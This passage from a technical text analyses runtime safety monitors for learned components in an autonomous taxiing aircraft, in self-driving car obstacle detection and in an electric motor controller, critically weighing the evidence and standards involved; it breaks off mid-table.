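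The invariant is that the aircraft stays on the runway or taxiway. Boeing wanted the network to track the centreline to within 1.5 m, whereas in a later NASA study of the same task the edge of the taxiway is 8 m from the line. A position error of 1 m is two thirds of the tracking tolerance but only an eighth of the distance to the edge, so a sensor that is too inaccurate for steering may still be good enough for monitoring.

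### Three monitors for one position

Cofer's preferred monitor integrates GPS velocity to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in the sideways velocity would make this estimate wrong by 3 m after a minute, so a computer vision monitor resets it. The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It also takes over when GPS is unavailable or has a larger expected error than the vision estimate.

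If both are unavailable, an inertial monitor starts from the last good estimate and integrates the aircraft's measured acceleration. Its position error can grow with the square of the elapsed time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute, so this monitor can cover only short outages.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager turns that monitor's estimate into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Both the slow and halt commands can depend on where the aircraft would stop if it braked now.

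Suppose the aircraft heads 5 degrees away from the centreline, takes 1 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs 35 m to stop and drifts 3 m sideways on the way. From 5 m/s it needs about 11 m and drifts 1 m. The monitor subtracts this drift and its own possible error from the 8 m. What remains is the largest measured distance from the centreline at which the aircraft may carry on:

| Speed | GPS, error up to 1 m | Inertial after 30 s, error up to 4.5 m |
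|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3.9 m | 0.4 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.0 m | 2.5 m |

The table shows why slowing is useful. If the monitor orders the aircraft to slow at 3.5 m, the aircraft reaches the lower speed about 6 m from the centreline, and the network has had three and a half seconds to correct its estimate before the monitor must halt the aircraft. Cofer adds that the monitor's own uncertainty may shrink in that time, for instance because GPS returns.

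The calculation assumes that the aircraft rolls straight ahead while it brakes, but all three commands concern only speed. If the network kept the nose wheel turned for a curve of 100 m radius, the aircraft would drift another 6 m during a stop from 10 m/s and leave the taxiway. Braking alone is therefore not a sufficient fallback at that speed. A trusted component also has to straighten the nose wheel, or the monitor has to allow for the sharpest turn the network can command.

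### How independent are the monitors?

The observation premise is well supported here. The aircraft's distance from a painted line is a simple quantity, and GPS measures it without using the network or the camera, provided the runway database gives the line's position correctly.

The three monitors are less independent than they look, because the vision monitor resets the GPS estimate and either of them can supply the inertial monitor's starting point. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which analyses the same kind of taxiing system, lists obscured centreline markings as one thing that can cause an aircraft to leave the side of a runway. Obscured markings can cause errors in the network and the vision monitor at the same time, and a reset then copies the error into the GPS estimate. If a false line shifts the estimate by 3 m, a monitor that should trigger a stop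 3.9 m from the centreline triggers it at 6.9 m, and the aircraft comes to rest about 10 m from the centreline, 2 m beyond the edge.

Selecting by confidence doesn't help when a monitor is both wrong and confident, but a check against the aircraft's possible motion might. An aircraft can't jump 3 m sideways between two camera images, so the check would reject a sudden false reset. A slow error, such as following a tyre mark that gradually leads away from the real line, is harder to catch.

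### Tests with badly trained networks

To provoke failures, the Collins team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The aircraft behaved unsafely without the monitors, but when they were active, a monitor intervened and kept it safe. The team also trained a network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors again intervened, commanding the aircraft to slow or halt depending on its predicted distance from the centreline.

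This fault is a good choice because the network had no bug and might have passed every test on images from the time of day it was trained on. The monitors checked only where the aircraft was going, so they needed no information about the light or the training data.

The tests provide little evidence of coverage, though. Cofer reports individual runs but gives no count of interventions or failures. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the monitors prevent harm in 99.9 percent of demands, the team would need about 3,000 demands without a failure. The tests also put the faults in the network, while the monitors worked with a simulated aircraft, whose GPS receiver has only the errors its programmers gave it and whose brakes perform as specified. The runs show that the monitors respond correctly to a bad network when the monitors' own premises hold. Tests with a real aircraft are needed to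 find out whether those premises hold on a wet taxiway beside a large metal hangar.

### ASTM F3269

The design follows ASTM F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft that contain functions nobody can certify in the usual way. The standards organisation ASTM first published it in 2017, which is the edition Collins used, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) replaced it. The new edition describes the uncertified part as a "complex function" and surrounds it with four trusted components:

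- an input manager, which checks data before the other components use them
- a safety monitor
- a switch
- one or more recovery functions, the standard's name for fallbacks

The input manager has to compare measurements with known models of behaviour, the sort of check that could reject a false reset. If there are several monitors, the designer must add an arbitrator to settle conflicts between them. The standard leaves the arbitrator's logic to the designer.

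ASTM also uses "coverage" in its own sense, for a region of operating conditions. Let each D be a set of conditions, with RF standing for a recovery function and M for a monitor. Coverage is then

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

the conditions in which at least one fallback can keep the system safe and at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. The designer must ensure that the system operates only inside this region. For the taxiing aircraft, a minute without GPS or visible markings would lie outside it, because the inertial error alone could by then exceed the width of the taxiway. A system can stay inside the region all the time and still fail in some share of demands, so ASTM's coverage doesn't replace the coverage figure c used so far.

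*ASTM F3269*, an account of the revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group, adds that the trusted components need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a steering error could be catastrophic, the monitor must meet level A, the strictest of aviation's five design assurance levels. One stated goal of the revision is to let developers upgrade the complex function with as little recertification as possible.

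That goal depends on the stable demand premise, which the standard mostly does not address. The standard recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms and warns designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poorly designed complex function. But none of its nine system-level requirements limits how often runtime assurance may have to intervene. A system using the morning-only network could meet all nine, because they concern the components around the network.

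### Which parts have a proof

Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the programs meet them. The team also modelled the architecture and used the AGREE tool to verify contracts between the components, in which each component guarantees something as long as its assumptions hold. For example, the GPS monitor might guarantee an estimate within 1 m of the true position if the receiver reports its own error correctly. The contingency manager might guarantee a halt in time if it receives such an estimate and the brakes perform as stated. AGREE checks that each component's assumptions follow from the other components' guarantees and the assumptions about the outside world.

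This rules out some serious mistakes, such as a selector that chooses an unavailable monitor, but it can't establish that the GPS error is below 1 m or that the braking figures are right for the weather.

The monitors need verification too, and Cofer describes them only as traditional algorithms that engineers have verified or could verify.

### Is the monitor really simpler than the network?

Cofer himself raises the main doubt, which is whether engineers can define monitors and a safe backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing, they mostly can. Integrating a velocity takes a few lines of code, and braking is a simple fallback. The vision monitor is more difficult. Its code is conventional, but like the network, it has to find a line in every kind of light and weather.

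*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a monitor becomes complex. In a typical aviation design, the monitor is assured to level A and the complex function only to level C, assuming that the monitor is simple. Checking that an output lies within a fixed range may not be enough for a learned function, so designers add monitoring for conditions in which the function performs badly, and each addition makes the monitor harder to verify.

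The team's next project, on collision avoidance in flight, was harder in this respect. The safety goal depends on assumptions about what other aircraft will do, and because an aircraft can't stop in flight, the fallback is a separate avoidance function that plans a manoeuvre.

Stopping can be dangerous on the ground too. A stationary aircraft satisfies the invariant, but if it is on a runway, another aircraft may be about to land there. Fenn and colleagues point out that designing a monitor to disconnect a function implies that losing the function is the lesser concern. Cofer instead lists avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway as a requirement alongside staying on the pavement. At an airport with 500 movements a day, one false halt per 1,000 movements would strand an aircraft every other day on average.

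The pressure to avoid stops explains much of the design, including the number of monitors, the slow command and a confidence monitor. The confidence monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, so that the aircraft can resume after a temporary intervention. If it wrongly approves an image, the position monitors can intervene again.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), He and Schumann try to avoid stops by using two networks. One had a small bias at negative distances from the centreline. The other did better there but made large errors at larger positive distances. Their monitor, built on the F3269 pattern, switches to whichever network performs better in the current conditions and uses a conventional fallback only if neither is good enough.

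They regard the choice as assured even though both networks are untrusted. That claim needs strong evidence, but the map of where each network performs well comes from simulated runs of about three minutes each. A thousand runs take 50 hours and, even without a failure, support only a claim of fewer than about 3 failures per 1,000 runs. The design is a good way to make the fallback needed less often, but the safety argument should still rest on the fallback.

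### A monitor derived from the network's tolerable errors

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), by a NASA-led team of Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, derives a monitor for when no independent position measurement is available. The monitor uses only the network's estimates. The team leaves the network out of the analysis and calculates which sequences of estimates, right or wrong, keep the aircraft safe, meaning within 8 m of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. The result is the weakest assumption, the one that rules out no more sequences than it must.

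In the simplest version, the taxiway has a left, a centre and a right zone, and the aircraft points left, straight or right. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight, but the network wrongly places it in the left zone. The controller turns right, and in the model the aircraft moves to the right zone and points right. Going straight or turning right again would break a limit, so the monitor accepts the next estimate only if it makes the controller turn left. That estimate may still be wrong, for example by placing the aircraft in the centre.

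The monitor can guarantee the aircraft's position without measuring it because the estimates determine the commands, and in the model the commands determine how the aircraft moves. In effect, it keeps track of the position by following the commands. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of zone and heading that the aircraft can safely reach from its known start.

The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the model of motion. A crosswind or a slipping nose wheel would move the aircraft without changing the monitor's state, and the monitor's error could accumulate as it does in the inertial monitor. Because the method replaces the observation premise with a stronger prediction premise, it is a poor substitute for GPS where GPS works.

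The monitor is easy to verify, though. With 101 zones instead of three, it has 301 states, and a computer generated it in 82 seconds from a model with more than 92,000 states.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated how often the monitor would have to abort. They ran two versions of the network on 11,108 images to measure how often each version made each kind of wrong estimate, then put these frequencies into the model. With the monitor in place, the model never broke either safety limit. The probability that the network violates the assumption at some point approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but much more slowly for the more accurate network.

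A probability near 1 sounds alarming, but any repeated risk gets there eventually. If each step has a chance p of a violation, the chance of at least one in N steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation is 63 percent if the per-step probability p is 0.001, and 10 percent if p is 0.0001. The aircraft has to abort after a violation, so the useful result is how long it can usually taxi before one occurs.

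The real figure may be worse than the calculated one because the model draws each estimate separately, based only on the aircraft's position and heading, while successive images of a taxiway look much alike. If 1 percent of estimates are wrong and the errors are independent, two wrong estimates in a row occur once in 10,000 pairs, but they may occur in nearly one pair in 100 if a skid mark causes errors over several images. The frequencies also apply only to conditions like those in the images. The morning-only network would need new frequencies for the afternoon, although the monitor would stay the same.

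### Watching the premises

An engineer can also monitor the premises directly. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues from the same DARPA programme, proposes this and gives the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. A proof made before the mission shows that it will succeed if certain assumptions hold, such as that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that the sonar readings have limited errors. Murky water or a strong current could make these assumptions false.

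Each assumption would have its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds. A logical formula then combines the assumptions that matter at the moment. If the estimates are accurate, the result is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is on track. The true probability may be higher because a broken assumption doesn't always lead to harm.

Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent. If four assumptions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, multiplication gives a 66 percent chance that all four hold, but the true figure can be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, depending on how they are related. Murky water affects several sonar assumptions at once, so Ruchkin and colleagues plan to model the dependence between assumptions.

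Their example also contains a mistake. They explain that the assumption "no missed obstacles" matters when the vehicle has detected nothing, and "no false detections" matters when it has detected something, but their formula swaps the two. A monitor built from it would ignore the risk of a missed obstacle whenever the detector reported clear water. The mistake is harmless in a position paper's illustration, but it shows how easily a short specification can go wrong, and a proof that the code matches the formula would not reveal it.

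On the taxiing aircraft, such monitors could track confidence in the GPS error or the runway database. Braking would be harder to monitor because, as with the car on a wet road, gentle braking gives little evidence of the grip available in an emergency. Ruchkin and colleagues also leave open what the vehicle should do when confidence falls. If it halts, every false alarm about a premise will cause another stop on the runway.

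### Aviation rules in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on complying with them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists the 2025 proposal and a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper among its current work.

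Under the 2021 version of EASA's guidance, as He and Schumann summarise it, developers collect evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished network, and then determine whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, they add safety risk mitigation, which He and Schumann provide with their runtime monitor. ASTM F3269, by contrast, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time.

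Under F3269, the developers could leave the morning-only network in place and rely on the monitors, whereas EASA's objectives would first require them to identify the operating conditions that determine the choice of training data, and explain why the data included none from the afternoon. This is more work, but it reduces the demands on the monitors.

The revised F3269 includes an example contributed by a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which a learned autopilot has a conventional fallback and the pilot as a further backup. The FAA and NASA also sought industry research on alternatives to current assurance methods. One resulting report, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, applies runtime assurance to the flight and propulsion controls of a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically.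 SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have also been working on AI guidance. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the objectives proposed so far dealt with the development process, and that practitioners still had little guidance on how to design an architecture for safety.

EASA's 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works together with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). An aircraft that taxis with no pilot involved seems to fall outside both categories.

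## Obstacle detection when the monitor also has to see

The invariant for a self-driving car is that no obstacle lies within its stopping distance. The taxiing aircraft can get its distance from the centreline by GPS, but no comparable instrument gives the position of a lorry broken down in a car's lane, so the monitor needs perception to check the invariant. It can rely on the car's learned perception and inherit its errors, or use simpler sensing that is easier to verify but detects less.

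*Certified Control*, a paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, argues that a conventional monitor cannot be verifiable, honest and sound at once, though it can have any two of these properties. Verifiable means small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing, honest means intervening only when the car is really at risk, and sound means preventing collisions in a wide range of typical conditions. Radar-based emergency braking is fairly simple and seldom brakes unnecessarily, but it may brake too late. A monitor that applies the RSS distance rule using the car's full perception can be honest and sound, but nobody can verify the perception. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sound, but it intervenes even when there is no risk.

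The argument is informal, and its force depends on how much a monitor needs to recognise. That may be less than it seems.

### Detecting that something is there

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three of them, the driving software did not detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her existence.

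They therefore reduce the monitor's task to detecting whether something is there. The monitor doesn't need to classify obstacles, because a car that stays out of every occupied area avoids them all. An object's height matters only if the car can pass underneath. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle causes unnecessary braking but no collision, so only overestimates need a strict limit. The monitor then only has to find a line on the road that the car must not cross.

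The reduction works best for stationary obstacles. A pedestrian and a motorcycle that are equally far away can travel very different distances in the next two seconds, so a monitor that cannot distinguish them has to allow for the motorcycle's speed in both cases.

### A lidar detector with a known limit

A rotating lidar sends out a column of laser beams at different downward angles. On a flat road, each beam lands a little farther away than the one below it, so the line between neighbouring points is level. When the beams hit the back of a car, the line turns upwards. Depth Clustering, an algorithm with no learned parts, calculates this slope and reports an obstacle wherever it changes by more than 10 degrees.

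The algorithm provably detects an upright obstacle if two neighbouring beams hit it. The slope has to go from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more. A single beam is also enough if it hits high enough above the road. An engineer can use the beam angles to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at each distance.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, build a monitor on this result. For their simulated lidar, the algorithm always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if

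$$y \ge 0.037x - 0.034.$$

The back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, satisfies this up to about 21.2 m away. The car has to be able to stop within that distance, less a safety margin of 0.1 m. With a computing delay L, braking a and available distance D, the highest safe speed is

$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

With L = 0.01 s and a = 7.5 m/s², this gives a maximum speed of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. With braking of only 4 m/s², as in the car-following example, the maximum drops to 13 m/s. The obstacle's height matters just as much. The algorithm detects an object 20 cm high, such as a fallen exhaust pipe on its bracket, only within about 6.3 m, which limits the car to 9.6 m/s even with braking of 7.5 m/s². The paper leaves regulators to decide how large an obstacle the car may run over.

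While the car drives, the monitor compares its own list of obstacles with the list from the learned software, here Baidu's Apollo 5.0. The monitor caps the car's speed and applies the brakes if the learned software has missed an obstacle that the car could hit. An obstacle on both lists does not trigger the brakes, so the monitor offers no protection if the learned software detects a lorry and then plans a path into it.

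The guarantee covers stationary obstacles, and also those moving away, which only leave more room. It has three further conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must come back, which rules out thick fog, smoke, and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the lidar on Waymo's test cars this means just under 18 cm at a distance of 75 m.
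- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The simulated lidar's nearest such point is 3.9 m away, so closer obstacles need another sensor.

The evaluation used 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. Excluding objects too close for the roof lidar to detect, the scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as possible misses. After inspection by hand, 153 of the possible misses were attributed to inaccurate labels. In the other 10, the algorithm had detected the vehicle but split it into pieces, so there were no real misses.

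This supports the geometry well. It is weaker as statistical evidence, because the people who designed the method also judged the doubtful cases and the same vehicle is labeled again in every frame. The number of separate obstacles must be far below 7,565.

In 800 simulated tests, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the learned software's output and started the car at 5 to 40 m/s, between 10 and 100 m from a vehicle in its path. At starting speeds below 17.7 m/s, the monitored car's results were identical to those of a car that brakes from the first instant, which is the best any monitor could do. Some crashes were still unavoidable, since a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and some runs began at 10 m. Above that 17.7 m/s threshold, the monitored car crashed more often than the one that braked at once.

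### Making the controller prove that the road is clear

In Perception Simplex, a beam that never returns leaves no point, and without points there is no obstacle to report. Certified Control reverses the burden of proof. The car may drive on only if the untrusted controller supplies evidence that the road ahead is clear, in four steps:

1. The controller chooses an action, such as continuing at the current speed.
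2. It selects lidar points that support the action. The lidar has signed each point cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent or alter any.
3. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the whole lane, and leave no gap above a set size.
4. If the check succeeds, the monitor passes the action on. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

A beam that returns from 100 m away has normally passed through empty air, so a dense enough set of distant points leaves no room for a large obstacle. If a faulty controller leaves points out, the resulting gap makes the check fail. The signature would also have to cover the time of the scan, or the controller could submit points from before the obstacle appeared.

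Dividing the work between controller and monitor helps in snow. A monitor that brakes whenever a tenth of the beams return early would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than that, and one with a much lower threshold would brake for snowflakes. Telling the two apart takes a complicated filter, which Certified Control puts in the controller. The monitor needs no information about how the filter works.

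Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the evidence as long as there was enough space ahead. Then they hung plastic cables to simulate fallen branches and misconfigured the filter so that it removed them too. The monitor found the gap and rejected the evidence. The paper describes these tests as demonstrations and doesn't report the number of trials, so they provide little evidence about coverage.

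The monitor has 82 lines of code, and the controller has 2,231, mostly from standard libraries. Formally verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, which has about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years. At that rate, verifying 82 lines would take about three person-months, so the integrity premise is easy to meet.

The observation premise is harder to satisfy. One setting of the gap size rules out obstacles wider than 90 cm at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph, which is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A horizontal parking barrier can fit between two rows of beams and leave no gap. A glass pane, like the door that could mislead the rover, is a more serious problem for the argument because the points from its far side are correctly signed. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it will sometimes stop for the bag.

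The method works less well for lane lines. The controller submits a camera image and the lines it has found, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program, the monitor caught several wrong detections, but it also rejected correct lines when queueing cars hid them or the paint had faded.

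Sunlight along a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line, so the monitor used lidar data to check that the line was on the ground. In one test, it correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But the controller calculated where the ground was and gave no evidence for it, so that calculation had to be trusted as well. Lanes are harder to check than clear paths, which are physical facts that are easy to check once someone has found the right points. Because a lane is a convention, checking it takes some of the same interpretation as finding it.

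### When the monitor may use learned outputs

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake hard when the learned software misses a car parked in the next lane. The learned software has lane information, but safety standards normally bar the monitor from using its outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which the monitor may use them anyway.

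They draw the car's software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another if the second depends on the first and could inherit its faults. The answer depends on where a learned function is in the graph relative to the obstacle detector that the monitor covers.

| Learned function | Relation to the learned obstacle detector | May the monitor use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No chain of arrows connects the two in either direction | Yes |
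| Upstream | The obstacle detector depends on it | No |
| Downstream | It depends on the obstacle detector | Excluded, because the link could create a loop |

The proof also assumes that the graph contains no loops and that every chain ends at one final function, such as the planner.

Suppose the obstacle detector misses a lorry and everything else works. The original guarantee covers exactly this case. If the monitor now also uses the lane detector, that extra input is correct because only the obstacle detector has failed. The monitor places the lorry in the correct lane and brakes as before, so the guarantee still holds.

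A fault in an upstream function, such as image preprocessing, might make the detector miss the lorry. The original monitor would still brake because it doesn't use the preprocessed image. If it did, the same fault could make it miss the lorry too.

The proof is correct, but it goes through easily because the guarantee never covered a faulty lane detector. The interesting case is when both learned functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes harm directly, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes harm if nobody intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of harm is then:

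| Design | Probability of harm | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 0.91 |
| Monitor that uses the lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 0.51 |
| Monitor that ignores the lanes | f₁ | 0.10 |

The paper calls the added risk marginal. That is true if f₃ is small or double faults are rare, but in this invented example the risk in a double fault is five times higher.

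The paper calls the two outputs independent because neither feeds into the other, but they could still tend to be wrong at the same moment, which would make double faults more common. In the experiments, a single network called TransFuser++ produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. If an engineer drew the shared part of that network as a separate function, it would be upstream of both outputs, and its faults could reach the monitor through the lanes, which the ban on upstream functions is meant to prevent.

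Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, just as a car with faulty brakes is, and that every design of this type assumes working brakes. They are right that faulty lane detection makes a car unsafe, but the comparison with brakes is weaker. A manufacturer can develop and test brakes to a high integrity level, while a learned lane detector is the sort of component that made the monitor necessary.

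The main experiments used the CARLA driving simulator, with 10 runs for each design and situation. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned software's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
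| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The increase from one completed route to seven is probably real despite the small sample, because when the obstacle is in the next lane, the new monitor usually only releases the throttle, while the old one brakes to a stop. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26 percent, and the setup assumed correct lanes, working sensors and static obstacles. Nobody tested the double fault, which is the case where the two monitors differ in safety.

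When the monitor in Synergistic Simplex rejects an action, it also sends the obstacle's position back to the planner and requests a new plan. It checks that plan too, and brakes if the plan is still unsafe. This doesn't require trusting the planner, because the monitor checks everything before the car acts. In a separate simulator, nuPlan, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. In the other 10, the planner did not find a way round in time.

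### What a detection rate of 93.5 percent means

The FAME framework relies on learned perception and checks the network's output for inconsistency. *Taming Silent Failures* tests this with YOLOv4, a widely used object detection network, running in CARLA. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames.

In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6 percent per scenario. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor detected 29 of those failures, which is the reported 93.5 percent. In one of the detected failures, low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished.

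A 6.5 percent miss rate would at best fall in the SIL 1 band for low demand. That estimate is uncertain, since with 2 misses in 31 demands the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 21 percent. A car in city traffic would also probably produce too many demands for the low-demand bands to apply.

The larger problem is that the researchers built the 100 scenarios to provoke known weaknesses, so the mix of failures reflects their choices. In both cases the monitor missed, the network confidently mistook a pedestrian for something else, such as a statue. Suppose the monitor catches every flickering detection but no confident misclassifications. If a real road produced 20 flickering detections and 11 confident misclassifications, it would catch only 65 percent of the failures.

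The count is also partly circular. According to the paper, the researchers logged a failure whenever the network's output broke the safety rule, and the monitor checks that same rule, so the two are largely bound to agree. The rule also applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so a person it never detects triggers neither the monitor nor a logged failure. Perception Simplex was designed for this kind of failure.

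The paper proposes a new rule for the two misses, that a pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator's data includes which objects are pedestrians, but on the road the monitor would need another source for that information.

The experiment did not test whether a fallback could prevent an accident after the monitor detected a failure, so 93.5 percent is an upper limit on coverage in those scenarios. *Taming Silent Failures* suggests splitting an ASIL D requirement, for example with the monitor at ASIL B, but the network would then have to meet ASIL B too. The split also requires independence, which is hard to show for a monitor that reads the network's own output.

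### Fog, glare and other shared causes

A common-cause failure is one event that disables two channels meant to back each other up. Fog is an example in perception, because it hides a lorry from a camera and also absorbs and scatters lidar beams. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m in clear air. Haze would cut this to 10 m and lower the safe speed from 17.7 to 12.1 m/s. Dense fog would cut it to 1 m. The speed formula still allows 3.6 m/s at that range, but the beams would not reach the road, whose nearest visible point is 3.9 m away. The detector needs a visible point on the road to find anything, so its guarantee would not hold at any speed. The car also has to measure the visibility before it can adjust its speed, and the paper leaves that measurement to other systems.

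The designs react differently to undetected fog. In Perception Simplex, the learned software and the monitor may both report an empty road, in which case the car drives on. In Certified Control, the evidence fails the check because the distant points are missing, so the car stops. Requiring positive evidence is therefore an advantage, provided that stopping in fog is safe.

The usual remedy is to add a second kind of sensor. Radar penetrates fog much better than a camera or lidar does, which is a strong reason to expect that fog won't disable both sensors at once. But they may still fail together for other reasons. They may share a power supply, a clock or a misaligned mounting, and both may have trouble detecting an object lying flat on the road.

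Multiplying two sensors' overall failure rates underestimates how often they fail together when the same conditions impair both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog, and 1 percent of obstacles appear in fog. Overall, each sensor misses about 1.1 obstacles in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about 1.2 times in a million. The true figure is about 100 in a million, more than 80 times higher. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog, because it impairs both sensors at once, even though neither sensor affects the other.

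A test in clear weather, like the one on the Waymo scenes, would make the pair look even better, with one joint miss in 100 million. Engineers can avoid that mistake by measuring joint misses separately for each kind of weather, but only for the conditions they thought to list. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that the two sensors miss the same obstacle less than once in a million demands, engineers would need about 3 million representative demands without a joint miss.

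## A neural network inside an electric motor controller

Some electric motor controllers use a neural network to replace a sensor, which saves money but leaves a monitor with less to compare the network against. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chip manufacturer Infineon and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes one such controller, in which the network estimates the angle of the motor's rotor.

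### The control loop

A permanent magnet motor turns because current in its fixed windings creates a magnetic field that pulls on magnets in the rotor. The pull is strongest when the field points a quarter-turn ahead of the magnets, so the controller needs the rotor angle at every moment. Field-oriented control, the standard method, repeats four steps, typically thousands of times a second:

1. Sensors measure the currents in the motor's three windings.
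2. The controller converts the three currents and three voltages into two of each, which are enough to describe the rotating field.
3. The network estimates the sine and cosine of the rotor angle from these four values.
4. The controller uses the angle to work out how much of the current produces torque, and adjusts the voltages until that amount matches the command.

Sine and cosine are convenient because they change smoothly when the angle passes from 360 degrees back to zero. The network works only at higher speeds, where the turning magnets induce enough voltage in the windings to reveal the magnets' position.

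The test motor runs at 6,000 rpm, or one turn every 10 ms. At the highest load in the white paper's tolerance analysis, 0.004 Nm, it delivers about 2.5 W, while a car's drive motor can deliver 100 kW. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that the motor does not represent a full automotive system and that a larger one would need retraining and validation.

The controller runs on Infineon's AURIX TC4x chip. Power Systems Design's *Microcontrollers for Embedded AI Application Development Receive Safety Assessment from Fraunhofer IKS* describes the chip's AI accelerator as compliant with ASIL D. That rating applies to the hardware, so if the network has learned a wrong angle for some input, a reliable chip will still compute that angle every time.

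MathWorks' *Accelerate AI Based Software Development on Infineon AURIX TC4x Microcontroller* describes a similar demonstration, in which the network runs on the accelerator while a separate core compares the network's angle estimate with a physical encoder's reading. The encoder would make an excellent monitor, but it already measures the angle, so a product that kept it would hardly need the network.

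### How wrong may the angle be?

Scholz and colleagues simulated angle errors to find a tolerance, checking whether the motor's speed stayed within set bounds of 2 percent for deviation and 10 ms for persistence. Constant errors from −10 to −5 degrees were acceptable at loads of 0.0025 to 0.004 Nm. They chose a stricter tolerance of ±3 degrees to leave a margin.

They then disturbed the network's inputs in seven ways. A disturbance counted as tolerable if at least 95 percent of the estimates stayed within 3 degrees.

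| Disturbance | Range | Tolerated throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Inputs multiplied by 0.95 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Bias | Offset of up to ±0.667 | No |
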